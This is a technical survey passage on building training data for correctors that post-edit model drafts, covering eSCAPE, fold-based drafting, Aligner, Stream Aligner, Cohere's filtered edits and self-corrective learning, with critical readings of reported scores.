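In *Towards Semi-Supervised Learning of Automatic Post-Editing*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022) found that the edit distance from an eSCAPE draft to its reference tends to be much larger than from a machine translation to its post-edit. They warned that the eSCAPE pairs teach "unnecessarily excessive correction". When they kept only the eSCAPE pairs with a typical edit distance and replaced the rest with artificially damaged references, the average translation edit rate fell from about 17.3 to 17.0.

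Another way to make training pairs is to start with the correction and generate a draft from it. In *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2016) translated German sentences into English and back. The English text served as the prompt, the back-translated German as the draft and the original German as the correction. They hoped the drafts would be as close to their corrections as in real post-edits, but the edit rate was 42%, compared with 26% for real post-edits.

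Even so, distant references can be useful in a first stage of training. In *An Empirical Study of Automatic Post-Editing*, Zhang and Wan (2022) first trained correctors on eSCAPE, on round-trip translations or on references with random word changes, then trained them all on real post-edits. On translations of software texts, the eSCAPE version did best with both model designs. With one design, it reached 72.2 BLEU, compared with 70.7 for round trips, 70.4 for random changes and 67.1 without a first stage. On subtitles, eSCAPE was clearly better with one design and roughly tied with the other. Zhang and Wan attribute its success to its drafts, which contain mistakes made by real translation systems. On drafts from a stronger translation system, though, their best recipe lowered BLEU by 0.9 points.

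Koneru, Exel and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Refinement of Translations*, found a similar limit with a more capable corrector. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to turn a small translation model's drafts into reference translations of recorded talks. On talks about computational linguistics, a subject outside the training data, the corrector raised the small model's BLEU score from 31.4 to 36.0. But when it corrected drafts from two versions of the stronger NLLB system, it lowered the smaller version's score from 43.0 to 40.1 and the larger one's from 45.8 to 40.9.

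COMET, a learned score designed to predict human ratings, rose by only half a point for the smaller NLLB model and fell by only a third of a point for the larger. Koneru and colleagues concluded that the corrector was rephrasing the smaller model's translations without harming them. They suspected that it struggled to find errors in the larger model's translations because it had trained on worse drafts.

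*North Small Translate* uses a stronger model's edits instead of references, and keeps a pair only if an automatic judge scores the edited version above the draft.

### When the drafts are too good

Reference answers cause another problem when the drafter has already trained on them. A model usually does better on its training prompts than on new ones, partly because it has memorised some of the answers. If a drafter is right on 95% of its training prompts and 70% of new ones, it will produce only 500 wrong drafts for 10,000 training prompts, compared with 3,000 for 10,000 new ones. The corrector then has a sixth as many mistakes to learn from. It also learns that drafts are nearly always right, so it changes too few of them in use.

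In most of the LMCor experiments, PaLM saw only a handful of solved examples from the validation set, so this leak was less of a concern. Pegasus, however, had been fine-tuned for the summarisation task, so its drafts for the training articles may have been unusually good. This could be another reason the corrector added so little to them.

Grangier and Auli (2017), in *QuickEdit*, suspected a leak of this kind in their results. Their corrector rewrites a translation after a user has crossed out unwanted words. To make the training pairs, they trained a translation system on a set of sentences, had it translate the same sentences, and crossed out every word missing from the reference. They compared the corrector with the original system, which translated again without using the crossed-out words. The corrector was better by 5.9 to 6.7 BLEU points with 4.5 million training sentences, but by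 only 0.6 to 1.6 with 160,000. They conjectured that the translation system had overfitted the small dataset and left too few mistakes in the drafts, but did not test this.

### Drafting in folds

The usual remedy is to make sure that no drafter answers a prompt it was trained on. Gangi Reddy, Sultan and colleagues (2020), in *Answer Span Correction in Machine Reading Comprehension*, did this for a system that answers questions by selecting a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article. They split the training questions into five parts, or folds, trained a drafter on four of them, and collected its answers to the fifth. They repeated this until each fold had been held out once, so every training question had drafts from a drafter that had not been trained on its answer.

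For each question, LMCor pairs each of the drafter's two highest-scoring wrong answers with the reference answer as the correction. It also pairs the reference answer with itself, so about a third of the training pairs need no correction.

The corrector raised the share of exactly right answers from 61.2% to 62.8% on the development questions and from 62.4% to 63.7% on the test questions. Averaging the predictions of two drafters, which uses as many parameters as a drafter and a corrector, reached 62.1% on the development set. The corrector changed 450 of the 3,456 development answers. It fixed 109 wrong answers, about 8% of them, and made 43 right answers wrong, about 2% of them. At those rates, its fixes and errors would cancel out if the drafts were about 80% accurate.

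The corrector was best at shortening answers. It fixed 38% of drafts that contained the reference plus unnecessary words, but only 9% of drafts that were missing part of the reference. Some of the correct drafts it turned into errors were hardly worse than before. In one case it changed "in the retina" to "retina", which counts as an error because the reference includes "in the".

Using folds requires extra training runs, and each temporary drafter may make more mistakes than the final one because it learns from less data. Adding folds gives each temporary drafter more data but means training more of them. Negri and colleagues used four folds for eSCAPE. Koneru and colleagues used two, so they had to train only two drafters, but each learned from half the data.

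In *Text-to-SQL Error Correction with Language Models of Code*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained correctors for systems that turn questions into database queries. They kept all questions about the same database in one fold, because a random split would have let the drafter learn its table and column names from other questions. They then collected up to 20 candidate queries per question and kept the wrong ones that would run, which gave them between 20,000 and 47,000 training pairs for each of three drafters.

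The correctors raised exact-match accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 points. But they were trained and tested only on queries already known to be wrong, so they had no chance to make a correct query wrong. A user would first have to identify the wrong queries to get the same benefit.

### Drafts made from the references

*Generate Then Correct*, which lists the opinions in a restaurant review, trains on drafts from DeepSeek-R1 rather than from its own drafter. DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model, makes these drafts by introducing errors into the reference lists. The two datasets have only 834 and 1,264 training sentences, so a fold scheme would leave little data for each drafter.

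Each opinion in a list has four elements. For "The sushi was fresh but overpriced", the first opinion has the category "food quality", a positive sentiment, the subject "sushi" and the opinion word "fresh". DeepSeek-R1 writes five damaged lists per sentence. Four each have an error in a different element, such as "food general" in place of "food quality", and the fifth has one of these error types, chosen at random. In a sixth pair, the list is unchanged. A filter removes duplicates, lists in the wrong format and drafts that plainly contradict the sentence.

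This avoids the leak, because the number of mistakes no longer depends on what the drafter has memorised. It also brings the reference close to the draft, so the corrector trains on small repairs instead of complete rewrites. The corrector raised the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, from 49.8 to 52.4 on one dataset and from 61.3 to 62.8 on the other. Without the unchanged pairs, it reached only 50.2 and 61.8.

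The drawback is that the damaged lists don't match the drafter's real mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 spreads its errors about evenly over the four elements, but the drafter most often gets the opinion word wrong. On the smaller dataset, 260 of the drafter's 430 wrong opinions had a single wrong element, and in 150 of those it was the opinion word. The corrector reduced these 150 errors to 138. The experiments did not include a corrector trained on the drafter's own mistakes, so it is unclear whether more realistic drafts would have helped fix more of them.

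## Human and model rewrites combined in the Aligner dataset

Reference answers are easy to obtain, but they often differ from a draft in ways unrelated to its mistakes. A person or a stronger language model can avoid many of these differences by editing the draft itself. Ji and colleagues used rewrites from both to train Aligner, a corrector that makes chatbot answers more helpful and less harmful. It comes in sizes of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

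### Three sources of corrections

Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions from public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Eight open models generated the drafts: three Alpaca models, two Llama 2 chat models and three Vicuna models. Removing duplicates and poor answers left 57,000 drafts, about two per question. GPT-4, human annotators and Llama2-70B-Chat then corrected them, and 50,000 triplets of question, draft and correction remained after another quality filter.

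| Source of the correction | Share of the original pool | Share of the 57,000 drafts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.19% | 56% | 32,000 |
| Human annotators | 27.10% | 35% | 20,000 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 6.69% | 9% | 5,000 |

The first column adds up to 76.98%, the share of the original pool that passed the early filters. The other 23% was removed before correction. The last filter removed another 7,000 triplets. The paper doesn't break these down by source, so the final mix may differ slightly from the table.

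When a draft already met their standards, Ji and colleagues used it unchanged as the correction. They don't report what share of the dataset's pairs this applies to.

### What the editors were told to do

The human annotators corrected each draft in two steps. They first used the question and the draft to write a harmless answer. They then used all three texts to write a final correction, aiming to make it helpful. The two goals can conflict because the easiest way to make an answer harmless is to refuse the request. The second step let annotators restore any useful content lost in the first.

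GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat received nearly identical prompts, in which the only task was to remove harmful content. They were to "make as few modifications as possible", use no outside information and leave harmless drafts unchanged. The prompt also mentions a set of rules and a critique of the draft, but the printed template has slots only for the question and the answer.

These instructions resemble the ones that professional post-editors of translations receive, and they should keep the correction close to the draft. However, the worked example in the prompt replaces every sentence of the draft. A user wants to embarrass someone in return for an insult, and the draft suggests some petty forms of revenge. The edited version drops even the harmless first sentence, which advises the user to stop dwelling on the matter. A model that follows the example more than the instructions will rewrite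 freely.

The prompt also contains no instruction to make answers more helpful. If the corrector learned to add useful detail, it probably did so from the human corrections, or from model edits that went beyond the prompt.

### Copying before correcting

Aligner trains with the usual loss, −log p(y'|x,y), where x is the question, y the draft and y' the correction. Ji and colleagues justify this with a short derivation. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the drafter writes y. The drafter and corrector together produce y' with probability

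P(y'|x) = Σ p(y'|x,y) q(y|x),

where the sum runs over all possible drafts. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the draft in the training pair. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log P(y'|x) ≤ −log p(y'|x,y) − log q(y|x).

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so lowering the training loss lowers an upper bound on the combined system's loss. This doesn't require access to the drafter's parameters.

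The strength of this guarantee depends on the drafter. For a 100-token draft, the last term is about 69 if the drafter would give each token a probability of 0.5, and about 230 if it would give each token a probability of 0.1. At 230, the limit is too loose to guarantee much. The inequality still holds when Aligner corrects GPT-4, but GPT-4 would hardly ever write the drafts in the training set, so only experiments can show whether the corrector works on GPT-4's answers.

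Before training the corrector on the corrections, Ji and colleagues warmed it up by training it to copy, using part of the training set with each draft as its own correction. A corrector that can already copy has to learn only where to depart from the draft. The idea comes from residual networks, whose layers pass their input along and learn only what to add to it.

Ordinary unchanged pairs have good drafts, but Ji and colleagues do not describe selecting the warm-up pairs for quality. The corrector therefore presumably practised copying harmful answers too, and the second stage had to undo this, so the amount of copying practice matters.

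The researchers used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training set for the warm-up and rated the resulting correctors on drafts from four models. They found that the warm-up improved the final corrector and that the benefit peaked at "10k to 50k". That range doesn't fit the proportions tested, because half of a 50,000-pair set is 25,000, so they may have meant 10% to 50%. They also wrote that the best proportion was hard to determine.

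Ji and colleagues also looked for an internal representation of the choice between copying and correcting in a 7-billion-parameter Aligner. They recorded the model's activations while it processed copied text and corrected text, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. Adding this direction during generation made the corrector change more of the draft, and subtracting it made the corrector copy more. The amount of correction varied almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted (R² of about 0.93). They also argue that the early layers set the amount of correction according to the draft's quality, but they show scans for only two question–answer pairs.

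### Reading the scores

Most of the results are net win rates. A judge compares the corrected answer with the draft, and the score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws).

In one comparison on helpfulness, Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner won 354 times against the larger Llama2-13B-Chat, lost 290 times and drew 55 times. Subtracting losses from wins and dividing by all 699 comparisons gives +9.2%. Ji and colleagues call such figures percentage improvements, but they measure how often one model's answers beat the other's, not how much better the answers were. Fix and break rates can't be calculated from the score, nor can the amount the corrector changed, since +2% can result from a few wins and many draws or from hundreds of wins and nearly as many losses.

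The paper reports two different averages for the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter version, 68.9% and 21.9%. They cover different tests:

| Test | What the drafts are | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Replies to emotional messages | +82.5% |
| DialogSum | Summaries of conversations | +55.2% |
| BeaverTails | Answers to risky questions | +27.6% |
| HarmfulQA | Answers to harmful questions | +16.1% |

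The first two rows average 68.9% and the last two 21.9%. The average for harmlessness over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA is 23.8%. The abstract of the conference version has 22.8%, but Ji and colleagues give the correct figure in another version.

The score on emotional messages mostly reflects a change in tone. One user was angry because their daughter had watched forbidden videos on her tablet. Alpaca-7B advised taking the tablet away. Aligner acknowledged the anger, recommended an honest conversation and suggested letting the daughter earn back her privileges. The judge was told to look for empathy and emotional value, which favours Aligner's answer. Ji and colleagues also set aside 4,300 prompts from the same source for training without explaining how they used them. If they trained Aligner on these prompts, its advantage on this test would be less surprising.

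GPT-4 made the first judgement in these comparisons, and annotators checked it. Since GPT-4 had also written more than half of the corrections, its judgements might have been biased towards its own style. A double-blind human evaluation of the 2-billion-parameter version somewhat reduces this concern, because the human scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were within four points of GPT-4's for four drafters.

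### Weak and strong drafters

The table shows net win rates for the 7-billion-parameter version with five of the eleven drafters.

| Drafter | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +38.2% | +47.0% | +70.7% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9% | −5.7% | +7.4% | +22.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | −6.6% | +2.4% | +4.1% |
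| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +69.4% | +30.3% | +42.1% |
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +16.3% | +25.8% | +28.0% |

Alpaca-7B had no safety training, so its drafts contained many of the faults that the corrections remove. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers already had a higher average safety score than the corrections in Aligner's training set, so a corrector that imitates those corrections can do little to make them safer. On the 700 BeaverTails questions, +2.4% means only about 17 more wins than losses.

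Ji and colleagues emphasise that Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat more helpful while keeping it safe. This was true on BeaverTails, but on HarmfulQA the 7-billion-parameter Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat less helpful. The 2-billion-parameter version did much better with the same model, with gains of 17.8% and 21.3%, so a larger corrector was not always better.

Aligner raised GPT-4's harmlessness scores much more than Llama2-70B-Chat's, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model, probably because of how GPT-4 refused requests. It often refused in a single sentence, which scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Aligner added an explanation of the risks or suggested something else to do. The judge preferred this, although a bare refusal contains nothing dangerous either. This also explains how Aligner could improve GPT-4's answers after learning mostly from GPT-4's own rewrites. GPT-4 wrote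 those rewrites with instructions to repair an answer, which is a different task from replying to a user.

Many corrections combine copying with additions of this kind. When a user demanded a social security number to steal someone's identity, Llama2-70B-Chat refused at length and offered other help. Aligner copied most of the refusal but replaced part of it with advice on protecting one's own data. Adding text can also make a good draft worse. When Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated a user on building a shelf from odd parts, the largest Aligner copied most of the reply and added a rambling sentence about support and encouragement.

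Aligner also made answers more similar in length. The drafters' average lengths ranged from 26 for Claude 2 to 286 for Llama2-70B-Chat before correction, and from 66 to 210 after. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and had the largest gains in helpfulness on the risky questions. But Alpaca-7B's answers improved while their average length stayed the same, so added length can't fully explain the gains.

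Six of the eleven drafters had also written drafts for the training set. If distribution shift were a serious problem, Aligner should have done worse with the other five. Averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, helpfulness rose by almost the same amount for the familiar drafters (22.6%) and the new ones (21.0%). Harmlessness rose by 29.7% for the familiar drafters and 16.7% for the new ones. However, the new drafters were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama2-70B-Chat and Beaver-7B, which was trained for safety, so most of them probably had fewer harmful answers to correct.

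### Mathematics, code and facts

A corrector learns little about fixing math errors from rewrites produced under a prompt that forbids outside information. With GPT-4 as the drafter, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised the score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, by only 0.11%. It raised the score on the programming test HumanEval by 1.89%, or about three of the 164 problems. It lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 1.2%, and the other two Aligner sizes lowered it by 0.5% and 0.2%.

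Weaker drafters improved more on MATH, by up to 12.8% for Llama2-7B-Chat. It is unclear how many more correct answers this represents, because where accuracy was low, Ji and colleagues compared the quality of the solution steps instead of counting correct answers.

The Aligner paper also compares Aligner with prompts that ask a drafter to criticise and revise its own answer. For GPT-4, self-criticism raised helpfulness by 26.6% and Aligner by 17.5%, but self-criticism raised harmlessness by only 15.3% and Aligner by 26.9%. A strong drafter may therefore not need a small corrector to become more helpful, though a corrector can still move its answers towards a particular safety standard.

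### Preference pairs in place of edits

Many existing datasets contain two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. Developers collect these preference pairs to train chatbots, but the pairs can also serve as draft–correction pairs without any rewriting, with the rejected answer as the draft and the preferred answer as the correction.

Like a reference answer, the preferred answer is not an edit of the draft, and it may be only slightly better than the draft. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets that Ji and colleagues used, Alpaca-7B wrote both answers. For this reason, they built a new dataset with drafts from more sources and written corrections.

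The Aligner team trained correctors on three preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and applied them to Alpaca-7B's answers. For comparison, they trained Alpaca-7B itself with two standard methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that score well on a learned measure of human preferences, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

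| Training pairs | Helpfulness against RLHF | Harmlessness against RLHF | Helpfulness against DPO | Harmlessness against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner's edited pairs | +24.4% | +21.9% | +49.1% | +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +8.7% | +8.8% | +33.3% | +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | +9.6% | +3.4% | +5.6% | +30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | +25.5% | +13.1% | +27.2% | +6.1% |

The corrector won more often than it lost in every comparison, so ready-made preference pairs can train a useful corrector. The table doesn't show whether edited pairs are better, because each row has different opponents. A high score may mean that the corrector was good or that RLHF or DPO worked badly with that dataset. Comparing the four correctors directly would have settled this.

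### No separate test of each source

Ji and colleagues also did not train separate correctors on the edited corrections from humans, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, so it is impossible to tell from their results whether the 20,000 human corrections were worth their cost or whether the 5,000 from Llama2-70B-Chat helped the corrector.

Sorting the existing pairs by source would not be enough for a fair test either. The paper does not describe how the researchers divided the drafts, so the people may have received harder or easier ones than GPT-4 did. The people also followed a different procedure, which included a separate step for helpfulness. A fair test would require giving all three sources the same drafts and instructions, then training a separate corrector on each set of rewrites.

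Human corrections are not essential for training a useful corrector. *Aligners* (2024), a separate project with a similar name, trained correctors only on data generated by a prompted language model. It added classifiers, called inspectors, that detect which answers need correction and guide a group of correctors, each for a different criterion. This system consistently improved several models' results on tests of instruction-following and resistance to harmful requests. This project and Aligner differ in much more than the source of their corrections, so comparing their scores would not show what the human work contributed.

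### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects a draft only once it is complete, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead trained correctors on single sentences. Each training example contains a question, the answer so far, the drafter's next sentence and a corrected version of that sentence. In use, the corrector's sentence replaces the drafter's, and the drafter continues from there.

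GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat made all the corrections, with no human involvement. They were instructed to rewrite bad sentences from five drafters, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. In one example, a drafter converted the base-12 number 1531 to base 10 and got 2989. The corrected version included the intermediate products and reached the right value, 2485. Lou and colleagues describe no check that the rewritten steps were correct, although the MATH dataset supplies the final answers.

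A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct on MATH problems by 3.5 percentage points. One with 70 billion parameters raised it by 3.6 points over 15 rounds of correction. A small corrector can help a large drafter because it only has to repair a step, while the drafter writes the rest of the solution. The training pairs also contained mathematical mistakes, unlike a dataset focused on harmful content. Either difference from Aligner could explain the gain, and the drafters also differ.

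Results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less stable. Lou and colleagues report gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness for Llama2-70B-Chat with a 2-billion-parameter corrector, both from round 7, which had the best harmlessness score. In six of the eleven rounds listed, harmlessness was worse than without correction, by as much as 32.7%. The helpfulness gain peaked at 76.1% in round 3 and fell to 9.9% by round 10, a decline the researchers attribute to increasingly wordy answers.

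They conclude that their method outperforms Aligner, which they list at 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness. These numbers match the smallest Aligner's results on HarmfulQA, but the new experiment used questions from a different dataset. The speed advantage is clearer because Aligner needs the whole draft before it can begin, and users waited ten times as long for its first word.

### Keeping only rewrites that score better

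All of these rewrites depend on the editor improving the draft, which even a strong model doesn't always do. To guard against this, the AI company Cohere kept a stronger model's edit only if it scored higher than the draft when training the translation model described in *North Small Translate*. An internal translation system wrote the drafts, and a language model scored both versions without seeing a reference translation.

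Each surviving pair appears in training in two forms. In the first, the model receives the source text and the draft. In the second, each error in the draft is also marked and labelled as minor or major, so the model can practise correcting errors without having to find them.

The filter removes harmful edits and pointless rewording, as long as the score is reliable. In Cohere's comparison with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments, a language model's scores agreed with people's in about 51% of pairwise comparisons, where ties were allowed. Scores from xCOMET, an older automatic measure, agreed in about 45%. A judge with this level of agreement will accept some bad edits and reject some good ones, especially when the two versions are close in quality.

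The filter also removes pairs whose draft was already good, because the edited version can't score much higher. The remaining set has no unchanged pairs, so the model may learn to edit too much. Cohere also trained its model on other tasks, including error detection, which may counteract this.

In an optional mode, the finished model translates a text, marks the errors in its own draft and then edits the marked passages. This raised its average quality score on the 2026 test of the WMT translation conference from 83.6 to 84.4. But the share of required terms it used correctly fell from 89.7% to 87.9%, so some edits undid correct choices. These figures reflect the whole training process, and *North Small Translate* has no separate test of the filtered pairs.

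Cohere used repaired drafts to improve the model that wrote the drafts, too. This model translated a text, a judge marked the errors, and a third model fixed them. The marking and fixing were repeated until no major error remained, up to ten times. Cohere then used DPO to train the translation model to prefer the repaired version to its own draft. The model's quality score rose from 76.2% to 80.1% during this stage of training.

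Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on its own draft answers and Aligner's corrections of them. With DPO, harmlessness rose by 57.1% but helpfulness fell by 51.3%, which they attributed to cautious answers with little content. When they instead trained the model to imitate the corrections, harmlessness rose by 63.7% and helpfulness by 14.0%.

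## Higher-scoring samples as corrections in self-corrective learning

Cohere used a score to decide which of a stronger model's edits to keep. If the score is reliable, a developer doesn't need the stronger model and can instead pair the drafter's worse attempts at a prompt with its better ones.

*Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck et al.) introduced self-corrective learning, a training procedure based on this idea. It requires only a set of prompts, a drafter and a value function.

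### From a pool of answers to a corrector

The procedure has five steps:

1. The drafter answers each training prompt several times, and the answers go into a pool.
2. The value function scores every answer.
3. A program forms every possible pair of answers to the same prompt in which one scores strictly higher than the other. The lower-scoring answer becomes the draft and the higher-scoring one the correction. Welleck and colleagues call these value-improving pairs.
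4. The corrector trains on a sample of the pairs with the usual loss. The sampling favours corrections that gain a lot in score and resemble the draft.
5. The corrector rewrites drafts from the pool, the value function scores the results, and they join the pool. Then the procedure returns to step 3. Welleck and colleagues call this last step exploration.

If the drafter solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts, step 3 produces 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The drafts contain the drafter's real mistakes, and the first corrections are in its own style, so the corrector doesn't have to learn unfamiliar phrasing.

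Exploration adds every new output to the pool, including failed rewrites. These can become drafts in the next round, so the corrector is also trained to fix its own mistakes. This helps prepare it to be run several times on the same answer.

Step 3 requires the correction to score strictly higher than the draft. This excludes pairs in which the two are identical, so the corrector never trains on examples of leaving a correct answer unchanged.

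### The sampling formula

Let v(y) be the score of a draft y, v(y') the score of a possible correction y', and s(y,y') the similarity of the two texts. For a given prompt, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to

exp(α · [v(y') − v(y)] + β · s(y,y')) / Z(y)

The first term is the gain in score and the second is the similarity. The settings α and β control how much each term counts. Z(y) is the sum of the exponentials over all corrections available for the draft y, so the weights for each draft add up to 1.

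Suppose a wrong draft has two possible corrections, both right. One has a similarity of 0.9 to the draft and the other 0.4, and β is 5. Both have the same gain, so the α term multiplies both weights by the same factor and cancels out. The remaining weights are exp(5 × 0.9) ≈ 90.0 and exp(5 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4. Training draws the closer correction 90.0/97.4 ≈ 92% of the time and the other about 8% of the time.

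The same cancellation happens for every pair when the value function gives only 0 or 1. Every gain is then 1, so α has no effect and only similarity matters. With a graded score, the two terms can favor different corrections. If α and β are equal, a correction with a gain of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 is as likely as one with a gain of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9.

Dividing by Z(y) also keeps drafts with many possible corrections from dominating. In the version published in 2023, Welleck and colleagues specify that each prompt is equally likely to be selected. Otherwise, a prompt with five right and five wrong answers would supply 25 pairs, while one with a single right answer among ten would supply nine.

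The similarity term gives these pairs an advantage over reference answers, because a draft can have several good corrections and training can favour the one closest to it. Welleck and colleagues measured similarity with a small ready-made model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to how many edits separate two texts, especially for computer programs.

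### Grade-school maths

The first experiments used math word problems. For the drafter, Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, to answer each problem with a short Python program. The corrector started as a copy of this drafter. A program scored 1 if it ran and printed the right number, and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Jennifer grooms each of her two dogs for 20 minutes a day, and the task is to find how many hours she spends grooming them in 30 days. The drafter's program multiplied the three numbers and printed 1,200, which is the time in minutes. The trained corrector copied the program and inserted a line that divides by 60. In another case, the drafter calculated Ralph's television time with 4 hours a day on seven days and 6 hours a day on seven more. The corrector changed the first seven to five, for the weekdays, and the second to two,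 for the weekend.

Welleck and colleagues reported accuracy both when the corrector rewrote every draft and when it rewrote only the wrong ones. Each draft received one correction, and neither model sampled at random during testing, so the fix rate f and the break rate b can be calculated from these accuracies. If a is the accuracy before correction, the accuracy after rewriting every draft is a' = a + (1 − a)f − ab. Rewriting only the wrong drafts removes the ab term, so that result gives f. The difference between the two results is ab, which gives b.

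| Problems | Drafter alone | Every draft corrected | Only wrong drafts corrected | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 97.9% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57.3% | 9.6% | 85.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17.1% | 34.5% | 33.1% |

On GSM8K, the corrector more than doubled the drafter's accuracy, even though it broke over a third of the drafter's correct programs. These new errors reduced the gain by only three points because few of the drafter's programs were correct. If it fixed and broke programs at the same rates, the corrector would lower the accuracy of any drafter that solves more than about 33% of the problems.

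The lack of unchanged pairs probably contributed to the high break rate on GSM8K, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the MultiArith corrector had none either and broke almost no correct drafts. The corrector receives the problem as well as the draft, so on easy problems it can usually reach the right answer again even if it rewrites a correct draft.

The column for wrong drafts needs the same caution as the results for database queries, since a user would first have to know which drafts are wrong. When only wrong drafts are rewritten, even random rewriting would sometimes help and never hurt. The paper doesn't include a second attempt by the drafter, which would have been a good comparison.

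On GSM8K, a fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters solved 18.80% of problems, and 19.50% after further training on programs it had sampled itself. The drafter and corrector, which together have 2.6 billion parameters, solved 21.26% when the corrector revised every draft.

### Word constraints and toxicity

Other tasks allow partial success. In CommonGen, a model has to write a sensible sentence that contains a given set of words. The value function was coverage, the share of required words that appear in the sentence. GPT-2 Large wrote the drafts, and the corrector raised average coverage from 91.38% to 94.58%.

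NeuroLogic, a method that steers the drafter towards the required words as it writes, reached 97.70% coverage without a corrector. It took about 2 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.8 seconds for drafting and correcting. Adding the corrector to NeuroLogic raised coverage to 97.80%.

In E2E, the task is to describe a restaurant from a list of facts. Coverage rose from 91.50% to 98.77%, above NeuroLogic's 96.91%. Human fluency ratings on a three-point scale hardly changed, going from 2.94 to 2.98. Some automatic scores for resemblance to reference descriptions rose, and others fell.

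For both tasks, the corrector made up to three attempts and stopped once a text contained all the required words. This rule can be applied in actual use because the prompt lists the words, whereas a math prompt doesn't include the right answer. The rule also keeps the corrector from damaging drafts that already contain every required word.

The toxicity experiment used sentence openings that tend to provoke offensive continuations as prompts. Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is, supplied the value function. GPT-2 Large again wrote the drafts, and a second copy learned to correct them. Welleck and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic.

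| System | At least one toxic continuation | Average of the highest toxicity score | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.31 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.27 |
| Trained with Quark, a related method | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.47 |
| GPT-2 Large with corrector | 2.6% | 0.171 | 11.81 |

The corrector beat two methods that retrain the drafter itself, and the text stayed nearly as fluent. The variety of word pairs fell a little, from 0.85 to 0.80. But Perspective API supplied both the training and test scores, so any blind spots in the service would affect both.

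Welleck and colleagues also tested adding written feedback to the corrector's input. Naming the most toxic feature of a draft, such as profanity, lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 2.6% to 2.0%. On the four arithmetic datasets, GPT-3 wrote the feedback, for example that a program should subtract 3. When every draft went to the corrector, for up to five rounds, accuracy rose from 74.31% to 81.76%.

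The maths result is hard to interpret because GPT-3 was given the right solution when generating feedback, and it output "Correct" when the draft was right. Feedback reduced the gap between correcting every draft and correcting only wrong ones from 5.5 points to 0.6, so much of its benefit probably came from indicating when the corrector should stop. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback leaked this information and treat the experiment only as a test of feasibility.

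### GPT-3 as the drafter

A developer could train a corrector cheaply on a small model's drafts and use it with a large one. Welleck and colleagues tried this with two versions of GPT-3. The second, GPT-3 Instruct, had further training to follow instructions and was much better at maths. The researchers also trained correctors on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts.

In the maths experiments, the corrector ran only on wrong drafts. The last column of the table below gives the highest break rate at which rewriting every draft would still have raised accuracy.

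| Problems | Drafter in training | Drafter in use | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fix rate | Largest tolerable break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic datasets | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 | 46.70% | 80.00% | 62.5% | 71.3% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 90.90% | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 92.75% | 52.0% | 9.2% |
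| GSM8K | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 | 6.96% | 24.30% | 18.6% | any |
| GSM8K | GPT-Neo | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.00% | 13.0% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 Instruct | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.92% | 14.4% | 24.8% |

The fix rates show that a small corrector can repair some of a much larger model's mistakes, even when it wasn't trained on that model's drafts. Training the corrector on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts helped noticeably on the easier problems and a little on GSM8K.

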